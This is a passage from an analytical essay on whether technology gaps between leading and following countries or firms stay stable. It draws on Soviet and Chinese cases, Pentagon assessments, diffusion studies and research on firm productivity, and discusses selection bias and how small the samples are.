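| Nuclear weapons | Not stable: the lead in new weapons changed hands | Closed, then reversed: from 60 in 1950 to 0.8 in 1980, by warheads | 1945–1990 | Soviet spending and spying closed it |
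| Quiet submarines | 15 years or more by the late 1970s | Unknown, though American submarines could follow Soviet ones undetected | about 1960 to the late 1970s | Constant American testing held it, and Soviet engineering narrowed it |
| Soviet mainframes | Stable at 7–8 years | Not measured | two generations, to the mid-1980s | Copying IBM limited it, and slow factories kept it open |
| Fastest Soviet computers | Widened from 3 years to at least 10 | Widened from 3 to about 6, on different tests | 1967–1986 | Poor components and weak suppliers widened it |
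| Chinese fighter engines | Closing slowly, from about 25 years to just over 20 | Closing, from 1.3–1.4 to 1.05, by thrust | about 2010–2026 | Tacit knowledge held it, and long spending and slow American progress narrowed it |
| Chinese airliner engines | Widening, now over 10 years | No Chinese engine in service to compare | 2016–2026 | Long testing and certification keep it open |
| Chip manufacturing | Stable at 4 to 5.5 years at each launch | About 2 in 2026, by density | 2015–2025 | State support kept SMIC in the race, and the lack of EUV machines held it back |
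| AI models | Loosely stable at 4–9 months | None, because the scores have no natural zero | early 2025–2026 | Copying keeps the follower close, and more computing power keeps the leader ahead |

All of these followers had governments that wanted the technology whether or not it made money. That probably explains why none of them gave up the way GlobalFoundries and UMC did with 7 nm chips.

The lags range from months to decades, but they are more similar when counted in product generations. The first Soviet copies of IBM's System/360 came out when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor. The WS-15 corresponds to the second-newest American fighter engine. SMIC, at 7 nm, is further behind, since TSMC has introduced three generations beyond that.

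A follower will stay about one generation behind if it waits to see the leader's product and then takes as long to develop its own as the leader did. The Department of Defense (1985) estimated in its annual statement to Congress on weapons research that major Soviet weapons took 8 to 15 years to develop, about as long as American ones. A Soviet design bureau that always started work when an American weapon appeared would have stayed 8 to 15 years behind, unless spying gave it an earlier start.

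The cases differ most in how much the follower could do with the knowledge it obtained. Soviet computer engineers and Chinese engine makers had foreign designs, and even whole products, for years before they could mass-produce equivalents. Chinese AI developers have often matched a new American capability within months.

### Why chosen cases mislead

Famous races tend to be close, because easy wins attract little attention. Suppose that 20 of 100 rivalries have stable gaps and that the follower soon drops out of the other 80. If historians write about 16 of the stable gaps and 8 of the others, two thirds of the published cases will have stable gaps, although only one fifth of all rivalries do.

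Followers that fail also leave fewer records. According to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, the United States led in computers by the early 1950s and the United Kingdom was a strong second. West Germany, France, Sweden and the Soviet Union had also built working machines. A fair sample of computer rivalries would have to include all these followers, but the Soviet Union gets most of the attention because it was the Cold War rival.

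Lists of lags usually omit abandoned projects, such as the Soviet effort to land a person on the Moon, which makes the average lag too short. A researcher could instead record a minimum lag, in this case the 22 years from the American landing in 1969 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991.

Choosing rivalries that are still under way creates the opposite error, because long rivalries are more likely to be under way at any given moment. If half of all rivalries last 5 years and half last 25, and they start at a steady rate, five sixths of those under way today will be long ones. The rivalries in jet engines, chips and AI are all still under way.

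A study's end date can also change its conclusion. Submarine data ending in 1975 would show a stable American lead, but data ending in 1995 would show that the Soviet Union and Russia had nearly closed it. Similarly, a study of SMIC would find a shorter lag if it ended just after the company launched a new process.

### Soviet industry as a whole

Studies of a country's whole industry avoid some of these problems, because they include steel and chemicals as well as famous weapons. *The technological level of Soviet industry* (Cooper, Davies and Jenkins, 1977, edited with Ronald Amann) compared Soviet and Western technology in fields such as steel, machine tools, chemicals, electricity transmission and computers. It covered both when each side first used an innovation and how widely the innovation then spread. In most of the technologies, the gap had not narrowed substantially over the previous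 15 to 20 years.

This finding rules out rapid catching up in most of those fields, but it doesn't show whether the gap was stable or widening. It also combines two measures that could have changed differently. In *Selling the Russians the Rope*, Gustafson (1981) cites Davies's chapter in the volume for the slow spread of new products, which often had only one Soviet producer. Gustafson adds that the Soviet Union never made more than ten copies of most of the innovations it officially reported. Comparing first dates would therefore make Soviet industry look closer to the West than comparing what factories used.

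Soviet industry could sometimes close a gap when political leaders gave a project enough priority. In the early 1970s it was importing American machines to grind the tiny ball bearings used in precision instruments, including missile guidance systems. It tentatively decided in 1971 to develop its own machines, and by about 1974 a Leningrad factory had models that matched the American ones in tests. The factory had made 53 machines by 1977, and output reached 234 in 1979. Gustafson took this history from Soviet accounts, some of them by people involved in the project, so the claim that the machines equalled or surpassed Western ones needs some caution. The production figures still suggest that the project got well past the prototype stage.

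Such successes were less common in civilian industries that already lagged. Gustafson found that the Soviet Union learned most from foreign technology in fields where its own skills were already high, notably military ones. It imported most heavily in weaker fields, where it had a poor record of learning from the imports. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* similarly predicted that the Soviet Union would keep lagging in generating new technology as long as it relied on imported plants for its most advanced civilian production.

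The Soviet Union bought or took foreign technology in several large bursts. *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes an influx of Western engineers and equipment around 1930, the removal of German factories after the Second World War, and the purchase of at least 50 complete chemical plants between 1959 and 1963. Each burst probably narrowed the gap in the industries concerned. If the gap then widened again towards a resting point, that would explain why another burst was needed later. But the study did not measure the gap before and after each burst, and advances abroad would have created new needs in any case.

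Productivity data cover a longer period. Soviet manufacturing output per hour worked was below 30 percent of the American level for most of the period from 1928 to 1989, and was about 26 percent in 1987. Measured as a ratio, the gap looks stable for around sixty years. Productivity reflects management, equipment and work incentives as well as the best technology available, so these figures do not show that every Soviet industry was equally far behind.

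### The Pentagon's twenty technologies

From the 1970s onward, the Pentagon also published regular comparisons of American and Soviet military technology. Its annual statement to Congress listed the 20 basic technologies it expected to matter most over the next 10 to 20 years. For each one, specialists agreed on whether the United States was ahead, the Soviet Union was ahead or the two were equal. An arrow marked any technology in which the relative position was changing significantly. The comparison covered technology ready for use, whether or not either side had deployed it.

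In 1985 the Department of Defense said that the United States had kept its lead in most of the 20 technologies, but that the Soviet Union was eroding it in some. The next year's table, reproduced in the CIA's *Two Variants of Unclassified Comparison of Soviet Union and the US* (1986), showed the United States ahead in 15, including computers, microelectronics, stealth, telecommunications and submarine detection. It was not ahead in the other five, which were nuclear warheads, conventional warheads, lasers, mobile power sources and aerodynamics. Only one of the table's arrows pointed toward greater American superiority, and the rest pointed toward equality.

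The Pentagon had been giving similar assessments for a decade. Its magazine Commanders Digest (1975) said that the United States had overall technological superiority, although the Soviet Union led in some important areas. The magazine's *Evaluating the Status of Defense Technology* (1977) again put the United States ahead in most areas crucial to its security. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Comparison of Deployed Technology*, the Pentagon still rated the United States superior in most deployed systems in early 1991, but judged that the Soviet position was improving in several.

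By the Pentagon's ratings, then, the United States led in most areas of military technology for more than 15 years, even though the same ratings often showed its lead shrinking. Several explanations could fit:

- The Soviet Union may have been catching up too slowly to change many of the ratings. The table has only three categories, so a lead that shrank from ten years to five would still count as American superiority.
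- Soviet gains may have been real but temporary, because the United States kept introducing better technology. That would fit a stable gap, and possibly a resting point.
- The list could change from year to year. If new fields in which the United States was strong replaced older ones, the overall lead could persist even if the Soviet Union caught up in every older field.
- The Pentagon had a reason to emphasize Soviet gains, since it was asking Congress for money. The arrows may have exaggerated them.

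The same table could support different conclusions. A covering note in the CIA file argued that the Soviet Union seemed unable to compete with the United States in supporting a space-based missile defence, partly because it was far behind in computers and sensors. The Pentagon's statement cited shrinking American leads to argue for a large research programme.

The results also depended on whether the comparison covered available or deployed technology. In 1985 the two sides were roughly level in deployed technology for strategic and land forces, while the United States led in air and naval forces and in communications and intelligence. According to the same statement, Soviet spending on military research and development had grown by about 7 percent a year for two decades, doubling every ten years. That spending apparently did more to help the Soviet Union field modern weapons than to help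 it catch up in the underlying technologies.

Of the samples, these tables come closest to a list of technological rivalries between the same two states. They show that a lead in most fields can last for years, but they do not give the lag or ratio in any field. The 1991 chart also shows how much the end date matters. It has the Soviet position improving in several weapons, but the Soviet Union ceased to exist before the end of that year.

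### Adoption across countries

Data on civilian technologies cover more countries and a longer period. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, followed 25 major technologies, invented over about two centuries, in 139 countries. They plotted a curve of each technology's use over time in each country. A curve that starts later means a longer adoption lag, and a lower curve means less intensive use after the technology arrives.

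From older inventions to newer ones, adoption lags fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones, so the gap in when technologies arrived narrowed. But the gap in how intensively countries used them was larger for recent technologies than for those invented 200 years ago.

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculated that differences in technology diffusion alone would have widened this ratio by a factor of 2.9, about three quarters of the actual increase. Late adoption explained much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explained the widening in the twentieth. Incomes could therefore diverge even as new technologies reached poor countries sooner than before.

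The evidence that adoption lags have shrunk is stronger than the evidence that gaps in intensity of use have widened. WIPO also found shorter lags, but little change in the intensity gap. If WIPO is right, the intensity gap has been stable as a ratio for a very long time.

Comin and Mestieri's grouping of countries may also exaggerate the divergence. Their 17 "Western" countries include Japan, which was a follower in the nineteenth century and later caught up, so the follower group lacks one of the clearest examples of a closing gap. Lags also varied widely around the averages. Those in the slowest tenth of adoptions were at least ten times as long as those in the fastest tenth.

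These results are about using technologies, which a country can buy from abroad. They are therefore weak evidence about rivals like SMIC and TSMC, which must master manufacturing themselves.

### Technologies that nobody won

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) that most important technologies have had no lasting national winner. Thomas Edison, Karl Benz, Henry Ford and Bill Gates became rich, but their countries did not gain lasting control over others through electricity, cars or computers, and every developed country now has all three.

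Alexander's main exception is nuclear weapons, which he called a binary technology because a country without them had no slightly worse version to use instead. Most technologies are more like the stealth bomber, whose invention left rivals with somewhat worse aircraft. He expected AI to be like this too, with a two-year gap meaning somewhat worse AI, unless AI suddenly became able to improve itself extremely fast.

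Some of his readers objected that temporary leads can have lasting consequences. The United States dominated car production for much of the first half of the twentieth century, and in the Second World War it had far more trucks than Germany, whose army still depended heavily on horses. But Germany had less industry and was short of oil, so better cars alone might not have changed much. The example shows that a lead can matter before it closes, but not that the technology decided the war.

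Another objection was that nuclear weapons were less binary than Alexander suggested, because countries kept competing over types of bomb and ways of delivering them. The limited value of the small American arsenal in the late 1940s supports this.

Alexander's examples are good evidence that many gaps eventually close, at least among rich countries, but weaker evidence that followers usually catch up. Countries became "developed" partly by adopting electricity, cars and computers, so looking only at developed countries leaves out most of those that did not catch up. Judging the result a century later also misses leads that lasted for decades.

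He also wrote that, outside the most extreme scenarios, a country that is behind can steal the technology and catch up. This is not a general rule, since China's fighter engines took decades to approach American ones despite extensive theft. Whether theft would let a country catch up in AI depends on how much of the leader's advantage lies in the models, which a thief can copy, and how much in computing power and skilled staff.

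### Firms and industries

Differences between firms can grow even when the firms have access to similar technology. *The Best versus the Rest*, a 2016 OECD working paper by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, used company accounts from 24 countries to compare frontier firms, defined as the most productive 5 percent in each industry each year, with all other firms.

The labour productivity gap between frontier firms and the rest widened between 2001 and 2013. In manufacturing, productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year at frontier firms and 0.6 percent at other firms. In services, the rates were 3.6 and 0.4 percent. At those rates, the ratio of frontier productivity to that of other firms rose by about 30 percent in manufacturing and 46 percent in services. If productivity at frontier manufacturers had also grown by 2.8 percent a year before 2001, the other manufacturers' lag would have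 lengthened by about nine years by 2013.

The firms at the frontier changed from year to year, so the growing average gap between the two groups does not mean that the same leaders kept pulling away. A follower could join the frontier while the gap grew. The figures measure the value of what workers produce, so a firm that raises its prices can look more productive without using better technology.

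In *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (2007), John Sutton followed individual firms instead, using market shares in 45 Japanese industries over 23 years to test two old views of competition. The historian Alfred Chandler emphasized leaders that stay on top for decades, while the economist Joseph Schumpeter emphasized how quickly new competitors displace them.

A long lead is evidence that something protects the leader only if it lasts longer than chance would predict. If a firm leads its rival by 10 percentage points of market share, and the gap drifts at random by about 2 points a year, the firm has about a 70 percent chance of staying ahead for the next 23 years. With an initial lead of 2 points, the chance would be about 17 percent. A large lead can therefore last a long time even if nothing pulls the gap back toward a particular size.

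Market share is also an unreliable measure of technology. A company can keep its customers through its brand, prices or distribution even after a rival makes a better product. Sutton's industries provide evidence about how long companies stay first, but not about how often technological gaps are stable.

*Catch-up Cycles and Changes in Industrial Leadership* (Keun Lee and Franco Malerba, 2017) draws on studies of six industries in which newcomers challenged the leading countries or companies: mobile phones, cameras, memory chips, steel, medium-sized jets and wine. In memory chips, leadership passed from the United States to Japan and then to South Korea. In mobile phones, Nokia overtook Motorola, then lost its lead to Samsung and Apple.

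Lee and Malerba explain these changes by "windows of opportunity", which can open when a new technology appears or when demand or government policy changes. A new technology can make the leader's experience and equipment less valuable, much as *Dreadnought* did with Britain's older battleships. The leader may also respond too slowly because its existing products still make money. Whether the follower benefits depends on how well it has prepared.

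By market share, this sample mostly shows leapfrogging, partly because Lee and Malerba chose the six industries in order to explain changes of leadership. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate how often leaders lose their position, but memory chips and steel show that a long lead can end even in an industry with high costs and difficult manufacturing.

### Why the samples give no frequency

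None of these six samples was designed to count stable gaps. They also measure different things, so adding up their results would not produce a meaningful percentage. The Pentagon rated technologies, Comin and Mestieri averaged groups of countries, and Sutton ranked companies by sales. Even the Pentagon's count of 15 American leads among 20 technologies shows only who was ahead in one year.

In these samples, followers do not generally catch up within a couple of decades. Most of the Soviet industries in the 1977 study had not, and neither had the average firm outside the OECD frontier. Leads are not generally permanent either, since adoption lags have shortened across many countries and technologies, and several large industries have changed leaders more than once. Stable gaps also occur outside military technology and secret projects, as the long record of Soviet manufacturing productivity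 shows.

The five case studies are too few to estimate how common stable gaps are, even if they had been a random sample. If 3 of 5 randomly chosen rivalries had stable gaps, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 15 to 95 percent. With 8 of 20, it would still run from 19 to 64 percent.

A better count would start with a list of rivalries drawn up before anyone knew how they would end. Researchers would measure each one the same way every year and keep recording it after a follower dropped out. The Pentagon's tables came closest to this, because specialists chose the technologies for their future importance. If the specialists had kept the same 20 technologies and recorded each lag in years, the tables could have shown how often gaps between these two rivals were stable, though not gaps between others.
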